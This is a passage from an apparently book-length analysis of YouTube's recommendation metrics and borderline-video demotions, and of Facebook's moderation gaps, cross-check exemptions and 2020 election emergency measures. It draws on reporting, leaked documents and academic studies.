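Watch time counts hours people spend on videos they don't value. Goodrow gave the example of his own late nights spent on random videos when he could have been learning a language. In 2017 YouTube began using surveys to correct for this. According to Arab News, the aim was to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently.

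YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and to say why. Only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's. Engineers test the model on answers kept out of the training data. Those answers all come from people who respond to surveys, so the test cannot show whether the model is accurate for people who never do.

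The made-up numbers below show how each target would rank four videos for one viewer drawn to conspiracy theories. YouTube's real system uses many more signals.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes | Chance of 4–5 stars | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading "match highlights" | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Compilation of random clips | 0.10 | 12 | 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
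| Language lesson | 0.06 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Flat-earth documentary | 0.06 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, and ranking by watch time puts it last. Adding surveys moves the language lesson above the compilation. But the flat-earth documentary does even better relative to the other videos, because this viewer enjoys it. Goodrow acknowledged the problem, writing that people may be very satisfied with flat-earth videos but YouTube still does not want to recommend them. A better measure of satisfaction could not fix this, so YouTube had to judge the content separately.

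### Raters, a classifier and demotion

YouTube decided to demote borderline videos, those just inside its rules, along with harmful misinformation. To teach a system to recognize such videos, its policy staff and others wrote about three dozen questions for human raters. Thompson, who saw the questions at YouTube's offices, reports that YouTube asks about specific problems, such as encouraging self-harm or contradicting expert consensus, rather than simply whether a video is harmful, because everyone defines that differently. Raters check boxes for these problems and say whether the video is satire. Up to nine people rate each video, and doctors rate medical ones.

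The raters evaluated tens of thousands of videos, and engineers trained a classifier on their answers. The classifier uses each video's title, description, comments and transcript, along with what people tend to watch before and after it. These viewing patterns help to separate a flat-earth video from a *National Geographic* video debunking one, since the two use similar words but have different audiences. The images themselves were often not much use. The classifier scores how likely each video is to be borderline, and the recommendation system uses that score to demote videos that are likely to be borderline.

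If raters disagree too much about a video, it usually does not count as borderline, and the classifier learns not to flag similar videos. A YouTube vice president said this often happens with contentious political topics. The system therefore works best on claims almost everyone rejects, such as that the earth is flat, and probably much less well on disputed political claims, which may matter more.

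YouTube announced the demotions in January 2019, starting with a very small set of videos in the United States. The videos stayed available in search, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. Mark Sargent, a flat-earth campaigner with 89,200 followers, told Thompson that the number of new viewers had suddenly dropped to very few.

### What fell by 70%

In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that US views of borderline and misinformation videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50%. That December, after more than 30 changes to the system, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average fall of 70% in watch time of these videos. The 70% figure covers only viewing in the United States that came through recommendations from channels the viewers did not subscribe to. According to a footnote, YouTube compared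 a 28-day average from September 17 to October 14, 2019, with the level when it began acting in January.

The 70% cut leaves out search, links from other sites and recommendations to subscribers. If recommendations to non-subscribers had supplied 40 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing, a 70% cut would remove 28 of those 100 hours. The total would fall by less if some viewers found the videos another way. YouTube did not publish total borderline viewing, though Goodrow wrote in 2021 that borderline videos by then got most of their views from other sources.

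The figure is also a before-and-after comparison without a control group. YouTube expanded its hate speech rules in 2019, so some of the drop may have come from deleting videos rather than demoting them. YouTube does not explain in the posts how it measured borderline viewing. If it used its own classifier, videos that the classifier missed would not appear in either the January or the autumn figure.

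In 2021 Goodrow gave a different kind of target, keeping recommended views of borderline videos below 0.5% of all views. This is easier to interpret because it sets a level, but it could still mean a lot of viewing, since 0.5% of a billion hours a day is 5 million hours.

### Checks from outside

The closest outside check on the 2019 change came from Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues including Chaslot. Over 15 months they examined eight million recommendations, imitating the "Up next" feature on more than a thousand popular informational channels and using their own classifier to detect conspiracy videos. MIT Technology Review reported that conspiracy recommendations fell by about 70% by May 2019, but then rose until they were only 40% less common than before. The match with YouTube's own 70% figure is partly a coincidence, because Farid's team counted recommendations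 to a viewer with no history, while YouTube counted the time real people spent watching. But the fall began just when YouTube said it had acted, which is good evidence that the demotions were real. The later rise is a reason not to treat YouTube's autumn figure as permanent.

*YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that sharing of demoted conspiracy videos declined on both Twitter and Reddit after the announcement. However, sharing of a broader set of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels increased on Reddit, so some of the attention may have moved to videos that YouTube had not demoted.

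It is harder to tell whether YouTube had been radicalizing people. An early journalistic audit of 1,500 political channels and 600,000 videos, described by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, found people moving from the center toward the extremes over time. This kind of data can't show what caused the movement. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. It found that far-right viewers were a small and stable share of those who watched news on YouTube, and it found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused this viewing. However, the records included only the pages people opened, not the recommendations they had seen.

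Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, studied a smaller but more detailed panel of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who had already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through outside links, and non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for the channels.

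As Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains, browsing data like this mixes what a person wanted with what the platform offered, so researchers also use automated accounts, whose behavior they control. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 such accounts on videos with different political leanings and then followed the recommendations. Channels they classed as problematic made up at most 2.5% of recommendations, but 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one. These channels' share of recommendations grew as the accounts followed more recommendations, especially for accounts trained on very right-wing videos.

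*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) examined what people would have watched without recommendations. Bots first copied real users' viewing histories. Some then kept copying the user's real choices, while others only followed recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan content, and the difference was largest for heavy partisans. This is compatible with Haroon and colleagues' results, because recommendations can include some extreme channels and still be milder than what a committed partisan would choose.

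The strongest complaint from users came from Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*, for which volunteers flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching in 2020 and 2021. Recommendations accounted for 71% of the reports, but that is about their share of all watch time, so this figure alone is not evidence that recommended videos were worse than others. The comparison with search is better evidence, since volunteers were 40% more likely to report recommended videos than ones they had searched for.

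More recently, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested effects on opinions directly by giving nearly 9,000 people a YouTube-like site with either balanced or slanted recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). The slant had little effect on people's policy views, though the experiments could not test the effect of years of such viewing.

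Studies that began after January 2019 cannot settle what happened earlier, because they tested a system that YouTube had already changed, and outsiders cannot rerun the 2016 version. In the 2020 panel, someone who had found an extremist channel through recommendations in 2016 and subscribed would appear as a subscriber who was already interested. Thompson mentions a researcher who interviewed people at a flat-earth convention and found that nearly all had discovered the idea through YouTube's recommendations. Those interviews leave out everyone who saw the same videos and was not persuaded, so they cannot show how often recommendations persuade people, but they suggest that some later subscribers began as recommended viewers. The 2016–2019 browsing study is the best evidence against a large effect before the change. It is fairly good evidence, but it could miss a small number of people whom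 recommendations affected strongly.

### Why YouTube could make the change

Advertisers were boycotting YouTube in 2017. That October, false videos about the Las Vegas mass shooting spread through recommendations, which a YouTube product manager called "a turning point." In November, press coverage of disturbing videos aimed at children led to a mass removal of channels. By early 2018 executives had decided to act on borderline videos. The deadline for the billion-hour target had also passed, so no company-wide target conflicted with that decision. Goodrow, who had championed the target, now helped run the effort to demote some of the videos that had benefited from it. Facebook's integrity staff did not have this kind of control over ranking.

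Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to decide how to pay staff as well as how to build software, and that it was planning a new metric called "quality watch time". YouTube had not yet decided how the metric would work.

By YouTube's account, demoting borderline videos also did little harm to its business. The company said the change would affect less than 1% of videos, and many advertisers avoided such content anyway. Goodrow wrote that when YouTube had earlier demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with setting no limits. If borderline videos behave the same way, the integrity and growth teams would have had little reason to disagree. Goodrow also said YouTube had no evidence that borderline content was more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views each than round-earth videos. But he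 added that there are far more flat-earth videos, so their total audience could still be larger. An average across all viewers is also a poor measure of how engaging such videos are to the few who find them compelling, and a personalized system is designed to find those viewers.

The exemption for subscribers is harder to evaluate. It rests on the assumption that people who subscribe to a channel want its videos, but PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* suggests that in 2026 a subscription is a weak signal of interest in any particular video.

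YouTube has not released the list of videos it counted, the classifier's error rates or watch time broken down by how viewers arrived, all of which outsiders would need to check the 70% figure. In 2019 it told the New York Times that, in its internal tests, people who watched an extreme video got more moderate recommendations on average, but it declined to share the data (Hmm Daily, *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense*, 2019). That December, YouTube said it was exploring ways to let outside researchers study its systems.

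## Countries and accounts that Facebook's oversight did not reach

Many of the fixes at Facebook and YouTube relied on a classifier that could recognize a bad post and staff who would act on the result. In some countries, Facebook had no working classifier, or nobody with the time and authority to act. For a long list of prominent accounts, it had both the classifier and the staff but chose to hold back. Users see the same result in each case, a harmful post that stays up, but the causes differ, and hiring more reviewers would fix only some of them.

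### Myanmar, Ethiopia and missing languages

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Hateful posts about the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook for years. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. That November, Facebook published an assessment, commissioned from the consultancy BSR, of its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The company agreed that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

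Language was a large part of the problem. In early 2015 Facebook had only two reviewers who spoke Burmese, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation by Steve Stecklow. Stecklow also found that Facebook's automatic translation had turned a Burmese post calling for killing Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar," so a reviewer who relied on the English version would have seen nothing wrong. Many people in Myanmar also used Zawgyi, a font that stores Burmese letters under different codes from the international standard, so a classifier could receive the same insult as two unrelated strings of characters.

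Several years later, Facebook had similar gaps in Ethiopia, where civil war broke out in the Tigray region in November 2020. Haugen told senators in October 2021 that Facebook's integrity systems supported only two of the country's six languages. (Linguists count more than 80, though most have few speakers.) That December, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, recommended an independent assessment of how people had used Meta's platforms to spread hate in Ethiopia.

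Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, reports that extremist language also flourished in Afghanistan because Facebook lacked human reviewers and AI for the languages spoken there. In Arabic, critics said, Facebook's crackdowns removed legitimate speech while hate and abuse continued. A system that processes a language poorly can make both kinds of mistake at once.

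### Why average accuracy hides a missing language

Little of what a classifier learns from labeled English posts helps it assess a post in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. Models trained on many languages can transfer some knowledge between them, but they are probably least reliable on slang, local insults and coded references, which often matter most in an ethnic conflict.

The overall catch rate is an average, weighted by how many harmful posts each language has:

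$$\text{overall catch rate} = \sum_i \text{share of harmful posts}_i \times \text{catch rate}_i$$

With made-up numbers, this might look as follows.

| Language | Harmful posts | Caught by the classifier | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered languages | 95,000 | 85,500 | 90% |
| Language with no training data | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| All | 100,000 | 85,700 | 86% |

A manager can learn almost nothing about the second row from an 86% average. The average also gives engineers a poor incentive. Catching one more percentage point of the posts in well-covered languages means catching 950 more posts, which improves the average as much as raising the share caught in the neglected language from 4% to 23%. The first improvement is likely to be much easier, because the well-covered languages already have labels and reviewers.

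In practice the average might not include the neglected language, because engineers measure accuracy on labeled posts, and there are no labels if nobody at the company can read the language. The reported figure in this example would then be 90%.

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* uses another common statistic, that the vast majority of the violating posts Meta removes are detected by technology before anyone reports them. This statistic leaves out the violating posts that Meta fails to remove. Suppose users of the neglected language report another 10 posts and Facebook takes those down too. Technology then detected 95% of the removed posts (200 of 210), even though about 96% of the harmful posts are still up.

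### Spending by country

Haugen testified that 87% of Facebook's spending on misinformation went to English, the language of about 9% of its users. Drawing on an internal document, Frenkel and Alba of the New York Times instead reported in October 2021 that Facebook had allotted the United States 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation, while North America had about 10% of daily users. Either way, the figure covers one kind of work on misinformation, not all safety spending.

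Facebook said the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom work in other countries. This is a fair objection to the 87% figure, but it does less to answer the concern about violence. Fact-checkers assess whether claims are true, and a threat or an ethnic slur may make no factual claim.

Facebook's broader answer was that it had invested $13 billion and had more than 40,000 people working on safety, as Ortutay reports. These figures don't show which languages those people could read.

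### Sophie Zhang and the fake Pages

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist on a Facebook team that dealt with fake engagement, such as likes from accounts with false identities. The company fired her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo on its internal forum, and BuzzFeed News published much of it (Fortune, 2021). She had given up her severance package so she could speak out to colleagues, according to *15th September 2020* (Willison, 2020).

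The method she described exploited Facebook Pages. Facebook allows each person only one personal account, but that person can run many Pages, which are meant for businesses, charities and other organizations. A Page can like and comment on posts, and one with a human name and photo looks much like a person. In Honduras, administrators of President Juan Orlando Hernández's Page created hundreds of these Pages to like his posts, which made him look more popular than he was. In Azerbaijan, the ruling party used them to harass opposition politicians and attack news stories from independent outlets.

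The networks were also hard to catch by looking for fake accounts, because a real person with a genuine account could control many of the Pages. Facebook's takedown announcements show how much the operators relied on this. The company removed 1,488 Pages and 181 accounts in Honduras in July 2019, and 7,665 Pages and 589 Facebook accounts in Azerbaijan in October 2020.

Facebook removed both networks long after Zhang reported them. She wrote in her memo that Facebook's leaders took nine months to act on the Honduran network, which used thousands of fake accounts and Pages. The Siasat Daily's *Facebook ignored global political manipulations, ex-employee claims* reports that the operators were back two weeks after the removal, and that Zhang was still playing "whack-a-mole" with them. In Azerbaijan, Facebook began to look into the issue a year after she reported it. The company had not disclosed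 that network when the memo leaked, and it announced the removal about a month later. The timing suggests that publicity helped, although an investigation was already under way.

Zhang had both too much authority and too little. She looked for political manipulation in her spare time and wrote that she had "immense influence" and "no oversight whatsoever." She alone decided which cases to pursue in countries such as Bolivia and Ecuador, which were outside the company's priority regions, reported by Rappler as the United States and Western Europe. But when a case implicated a president, she could not get the network removed without the agreement of more senior people, who had other priorities. MediaWell's *How Facebook let fake engagement distort global politics* reproduces passages of the memo from The Guardian in which she called herself a "low-level" data scientist and wrote of the people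 behind these campaigns, "We simply didn't care enough to stop them."

"Didn't care" is Zhang's interpretation, and the dates are stronger evidence. According to Fortune, Facebook has not disputed the facts of her story, though it has tried to play down her importance. Facebook told BuzzFeed that it had specialized teams working full time on such campaigns, had removed more than 100 networks, and investigated each issue carefully before acting, including the ones Zhang raised. Investigating a president's supporters does require care, because a mistaken accusation could do real damage. That could explain some of the nine months in Honduras, but it doesn't explain well why Facebook waited a year to start looking at Azerbaijan.

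### How cross-check became an exemption

In 2013, Facebook started the program now called cross-check to avoid embarrassing mistakes. At the time of the Oversight Board's review, Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions on content a day. The Board points out that even if 99% were right, a million a day would be wrong. Few people notice most such errors, but many would notice if Facebook deleted a president's speech or a war reporter's footage.

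Facebook staff made lists of accounts whose posts should get a second review before being removed. Facebook usually removes a post immediately if it appears to break the rules, but a listed user's post stays up until someone has reviewed it again. The second reviewer can also consider context and apply exceptions that most people's posts never get, so the post is more likely to stay up.

Until September 2020, most employees could add a name to the cross-check list, according to Meta. An employee who added a celebrity avoided a possible crisis, but users might see a harmful post for longer as a result. Eligible groups included human rights defenders, journalists and government officials, but also high-value advertisers, whom Meta lists partly "to protect revenue." The R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check* describes how the list grew to millions of people and often shielded abuse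 by the people on it.

In 2019, a confidential internal review at Facebook found that favoritism toward users on its cross-check list was widespread and "not publicly defensible", and that these users could break the rules without consequences. The public learned of the review in September 2021, when Jeff Horwitz reported on it in the Wall Street Journal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*, Horwitz found that the system exempted some users from certain rules and others from all of them.

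One of Horwitz's examples was the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who in 2019 posted nude images of a woman who had accused him of rape. About 56 million people saw them before Facebook removed them. Posts by listed users that Facebook would otherwise have removed got billions of views in total, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

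Even where Facebook intended only a second review, a shortage of reviewers could create a temporary exemption, because posts stayed up while they waited. If 5,000 posts a day entered the queue and reviewers could handle 4,500, then after 50 days 25,000 posts would be waiting, and a new one would take more than five days to reach a reviewer. These numbers are hypothetical, but the program did have a backlog, and Meta told the Oversight Board that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. Posts usually get most of their views early, so removing them after that long does little good.

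The Board's opinion, published in December 2022, concluded that Meta had built the program more around business interests than around human rights, contrary to Meta's claim. The Board also found no evidence that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. This seems like the most serious finding, because greater accuracy was the entire justification for leaving the posts up. Without that measurement, Meta could not tell how much cross-check was correcting mistakes and how much it was letting powerful users break the rules.

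### What Meta changed and what it kept

Before the opinion, Meta had limited who could add accounts to the list and started annual audits. It had also built a system that selects posts for a second review by the risk of a mistake, using factors such as the topic and expected reach. This made posts from all 3 billion users eligible, according to *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (Clegg, 2021), a page that Meta later updated. The change is an improvement because an unknown activist can now get the same kind of check. But Meta kept the special list, which it put at about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021.

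The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023 Meta said it would carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five. In its detailed reply, Meta promised to clear the backlog and to publish how many accounts benefit from "technical corrections", which automatically block certain kinds of enforcement. It also said it already removed extremely severe content while a review was pending.

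Meta refused to label the accounts of listed politicians, business partners and media organizations, saying that labels would attract attackers and encourage people to game the system. That is plausible for some accounts, and the Board had asked for labels only for certain categories. Meta's refusal to publish how many views rule-breaking posts get during delays is much harder to justify, because a total would identify nobody. Meta answered that it already reported prevalence, but prevalence is a platform-wide average and cannot show how much harm one program causes.

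Meta also declined to drop accounts from the list solely because they had broken the rules often. It argued that a mistaken removal involving such an account could still do serious damage. This is true, but Meta counted damage to its own business interests, so a valuable advertiser could repeatedly break the rules and remain protected unless it collected enough strikes to lose its account.

Meta was still implementing the Board's opinion in 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* describes product teams making more use of a system that sends a decision to several reviewers and takes a majority vote, as part of this "ongoing implementation."

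Meta's cross-check list had more than 799,000 US entries in August 2025, up from 13,500 in November 2020, according to *Meta's cross-check list grew 59-fold to 799,000 US accounts by 2025* (Rijo, 2026). The 59-fold increase is hard to interpret because other sources put the program in the millions around 2020, so the figures probably count different things. Meta's own figure of 660,000 is a more useful comparison. It was worldwide, and the 2025 figure is higher even though it covers only the United States. Unless Meta changed what it counts, the list has grown despite the audits that were supposed to control it.

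*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that these numbers emerged in New Mexico's 2026 lawsuit against Meta, which ended in a $25 billion penalty for misleading users. Zuckerberg said in a deposition that he had not seen the list and was not sure whether Meta had adopted the Board's fixes. He disputed that the list contradicted Facebook's public promises to enforce its rules without exception, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*.

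### Was there simply not enough staff?

Facebook could not review everything, so it had to assign its staff where they would do the most good. Guy Rosen, its vice president of integrity, made roughly this argument to Zhang in 2019, according to The Guardian, saying the company should start with the top countries and priority areas and then work down.

Assigning reviewers to the countries with the most Facebook users can miss the places where they would prevent the most harm. The value of another reviewer depends on how many people are at risk, how bad the harm could be and how much that reviewer adds to the existing team. In 2015, a third Burmese speaker would have increased the Burmese team by half, while another English speaker would have made almost no difference. A country with relatively few users can therefore deserve the next hire, especially if mass violence is a realistic possibility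 there.

Facebook did not consistently follow its own judgments of risk either. Its staff had already proposed changes for countries at risk of violence, such as removing downstream MSI. These changes work in any language without a classifier or a reviewer, so they partly address the staffing problem. But Zuckerberg required that such changes not materially reduce MSI, a condition unrelated to staffing.

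Facebook also chose how many staff to employ. Rappler notes that in 2019 the company had over $70 billion in revenue and about $18 billion in profit, and had said it would spend more than $3.7 billion on safety and security. If a reviewer cost $50,000 a year, which is only a guess, 100 more would have cost $5 million, less than 0.03% of the profit. Money was probably not the main obstacle to covering a few more languages, though finding and training people who speak them takes time.

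The defense is somewhat stronger in Zhang's case. Experienced investigators are scarcer than reviewers, and the return of the Honduran network shows that one takedown can create months of further work. This helps explain why nobody else was looking at Honduras. The defense is less convincing for the period after Zhang found and reported the network, because much of the remaining delay was spent getting someone to treat the case as important.

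The shortage of reviewers is a reason to change the cross-check policy. Enforcement mistakes and harmful posts both affect more people when an account has millions of followers, so it makes as much sense to review those posts quickly, or hide them until they are reviewed, as it does to review them carefully. Instead, Facebook left them up while they waited for review. A better classifier would not have solved this, because it would have flagged more posts from listed accounts. Without more reviewers or a shorter list, each of those posts would have stayed up even longer.

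## Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 US election

When reviewers can't keep up with harmful posts, a platform can slow the spread of posts that look risky. For the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook prepared 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary restrictions that it could switch on in a crisis. It rolled back at least 34 of them after the vote. When supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, to stop Congress from confirming his defeat, Facebook staff hurried to restore many of the restrictions.

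The most detailed public account is a leaked draft memo by staff of the January 6th Committee (2023), the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. The staff had Facebook's full list of measures but gave dates for only twelve. They openly criticize the company, though they cite internal documents for most of their figures.

### Demoting posts on weak evidence

Facebook's Civic Integrity team, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, spent more than a year preparing for the election. One of its measures lowered a post's ranking by the same percentage as a classifier's confidence that the post broke a rule, so a post rated 10% likely to be hate speech was demoted by 10%. One employee called this measure "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence."

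This helped because Facebook's classifiers were much weaker than outsiders assumed. Engineers judge a classifier by its precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, and its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags. Facebook acted automatically against hate speech only at 95% precision. According to the same employee, recall at that precision was about 1%, and raising it to even 10% meant accepting precision below 25%. These rates work out roughly as follows for every 10,000 hateful posts.

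| Precision | Recall | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 100 | 5 |
| 25% | 10% | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Deleting 3,000 harmless posts to catch 1,000 hateful ones would be hard to defend. Showing all 4,000 posts to somewhat fewer people does much less damage to the harmless ones, so Facebook could demote posts on far weaker evidence than it needed to delete them. The employee estimated that demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as removal did.

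Zuckerberg had considered this measure in April 2020, when he also restricted changes to downstream MSI. He limited its strength because it would likely affect MSI, and later allowed full strength only as an emergency measure. Facebook turned it on for hate speech at 25% strength on October 20 and raised it to 100% on October 28.

### Slowing groups and favoring better news

Other measures targeted Facebook groups, which could gain hundreds of thousands of members before a classifier had enough posts to assess them. In October Facebook stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, and then all US "civic" groups, those with a lot of political content. Among its earlier recommendations of civic groups, 14.6% of views were of groups it later took down for breaking its rules, compared with 0.8% for other groups.

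Facebook also capped group invitations at 100 per person per day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. A policy executive recalled that Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, had earlier been a "hard 'no'" on limiting invitations, when 500 users accounted for 70,000 invitations to groups with vaccine misinformation.

A third kind of measure changed which news people saw. Facebook scored publishers on "news ecosystem quality", and from November 7 it boosted high-scoring publishers and demoted low-scoring ones. Zuckerberg had delayed this in October out of a reasonable concern about changing people's news sources just before they voted. But false claims of fraud spread quickly once voting ended, and low-scoring publishers supplied up to 70% of the posts from Pages that attacked the election's legitimacy.

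Evidence on the effects of individual measures is limited. According to an internal chart, a penalty for repeat sharers of misinformation cut views of misinformation in civic groups by about 42%. But misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat, so much of the drop may have come from people seeing fewer group posts.

The evidence is better for the measures as a whole. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) traced about a billion reshared posts from July 2020 to February 2021. The spread and reach of misinformation were much lower during periods of aggressive moderation around the election. This is a comparison over time, so other events may have contributed to the difference.

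### The December rollback

The committee's staff listed when Facebook turned some of the measures on and off.

| Measure | On | Off | Restored | Off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting likely incitement in proportion to confidence | Oct 26 | Dec 3 | Jan 6 | Late January |
| Freezing comments in groups with many hateful or violent comments | Late October | Dec 1 | Jan 6 | Jan 29 |
| Demoting repeat sharers of misinformation | Nov 5 | Dec 3 | Jan 14 | Jan 29 |
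| Boosting high-quality news and demoting low-quality news | Nov 7 | Dec 10 | Jan 13 | Feb 16 |
| Not recommending groups under 21 days old | Oct 4 | Kept | | |

Facebook thought the emergency had passed. Its measure of violence and incitement rose by as much as 45% after the vote but was back to its earlier level by the start of December. On December 7 the company's security team judged that the protests were "losing momentum." But Facebook made both assessments while its restrictions were in place, so it could not tell from them what would happen without the restrictions.

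The political dispute also continued. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections in place until Georgia's Senate runoff elections on January 5. Facebook's leaders decided that a state election did not qualify, because they had designed the measures for national events that might overwhelm normal processes.

On December 8 an employee noted that Facebook had mistakenly switched off three group measures too early, including the comment freeze. The company left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and fixing it was not "worth the risk."

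Facebook dissolved the Civic Integrity team during the same weeks. On December 2, Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, announced that its work would move to several other teams. Facebook said this would spread the team's expertise through the company. Haugen, who had worked on the team, believed it weakened integrity work at a critical time. Managers had discussed the plan since the summer, before the election, but it broke up the group that knew the emergency measures best while Facebook was deciding which to keep.

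Chakrabarti later complained to Facebook's human resources department about his boss, Rosen. He wrote that he had proposed a working group on efforts to delegitimize the election, and that Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action." This is only Chakrabarti's side of the dispute, but Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organizations, also recalled that the company did not follow up on the proposal before January 6.

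Haugen told senators in October 2021 that Facebook had returned to its old settings to regain growth. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that "the measures we did need remained in place well into February", according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021). Some measures did stay on throughout, but others active in February had been off for a month before Facebook restored them. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) counted as many as 22 measures rolled back, fewer than the 34 in the committee memo.

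On January 6, users reported posts for inciting violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Fortune (2021) reports that managers approved several more measures at emergency meetings after rioters had entered the Capitol.

### How Facebook missed a movement

The first "Stop the Steal" group lasted 22 hours and 23 minutes. By the time Facebook removed it on November 5, it had 361,292 members and more than 200,000 comments. Facebook removed it because of calls for violence, but had no rule against falsely claiming that an election was stolen. When organizers set up new groups, staff had to wait for each one to collect enough strikes under other rules. Facebook acted against 43 of the 321 such groups that appeared by the end of November.

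In March 2021, an internal task force explained what had gone wrong in a review that BuzzFeed News published in full. Most posts and comments broke no rule when reviewers looked at them individually, and Facebook could remove a group only after the group passed a threshold of violations. If removal takes three strikes and organizers run 100 groups with two strikes each, the movement has 200 recorded violations but every group stays up. Automated detection also missed many violations, which made the problem worse. If it catches one violation in a hundred, a group with three strikes may have committed 300.

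Nearly 43% of the groups had at least five posts or comments that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*. Facebook received few reports from users inside such groups, and staff suspected that members were too like-minded to object.

The task force found that 67% of people who joined Stop the Steal groups came through invitations, and that 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of the 137 helped run other Stop the Steal groups. This is evidence of coordination, but the movement also had genuine support. A third of members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people.

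Facebook's rules for organized campaigns mostly targeted fake accounts, which it had focused on since Russian interference in the 2016 election. Most Stop the Steal organizers used their own names. The task force called the problem "coordinated authentic harm" and admitted that Facebook had little policy for it. Sophie Zhang found almost the reverse problem in Honduras, where a few people used fake Pages to look like many.

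Fishman told the committee that Facebook could not have banned attacks on the election's legitimacy without silencing a large part of the political right, including politicians and publishers. He still thought Facebook should have acted more forcefully. It could have taken the narrower step of designating Stop the Steal a "violence-inducing conspiracy network", as it had done with the QAnon conspiracy movement, but it chose not to.

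The task force believed it did better with the Patriot Party, a related movement that recruited Stop the Steal members in early 2021. After Facebook shut down a group, staff looked for other groups that its members joined in large numbers and temporarily restricted them. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal, and the task force credited its own work for much of this. But by then there was no longer an election result to overturn, and the movement might have faded anyway.

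### Experiments during the emergency

Meta was also working with outside academics on experiments that ran from late September to late December 2020. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, who had agreed to take part, were randomly assigned either a chronological feed or the normal ranking.

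The chronological groups spent less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. But after three months, the researchers found no significant change in polarization, either in people's positions on issues or in how they felt about the other party.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* reports another three-month test by the same team, in which some of about 23,000 Facebook users got feeds with no reshared posts. Users without reshares saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about current news at the end, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

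*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that these experiments, like the companies' own A/B tests, could not measure any effect that ranking has by changing what people post.

The participants had also used ranked feeds for years, and a later experiment on X suggests that this matters. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied 4,965 American users in 2023 and found that the ranked feed made some of their political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. One reason is that people kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. X in 2023 was very different from Facebook in 2020, but the result is a good reason not to assume that turning off a ranking system undoes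 its effects.

### What was the comparison group seeing?

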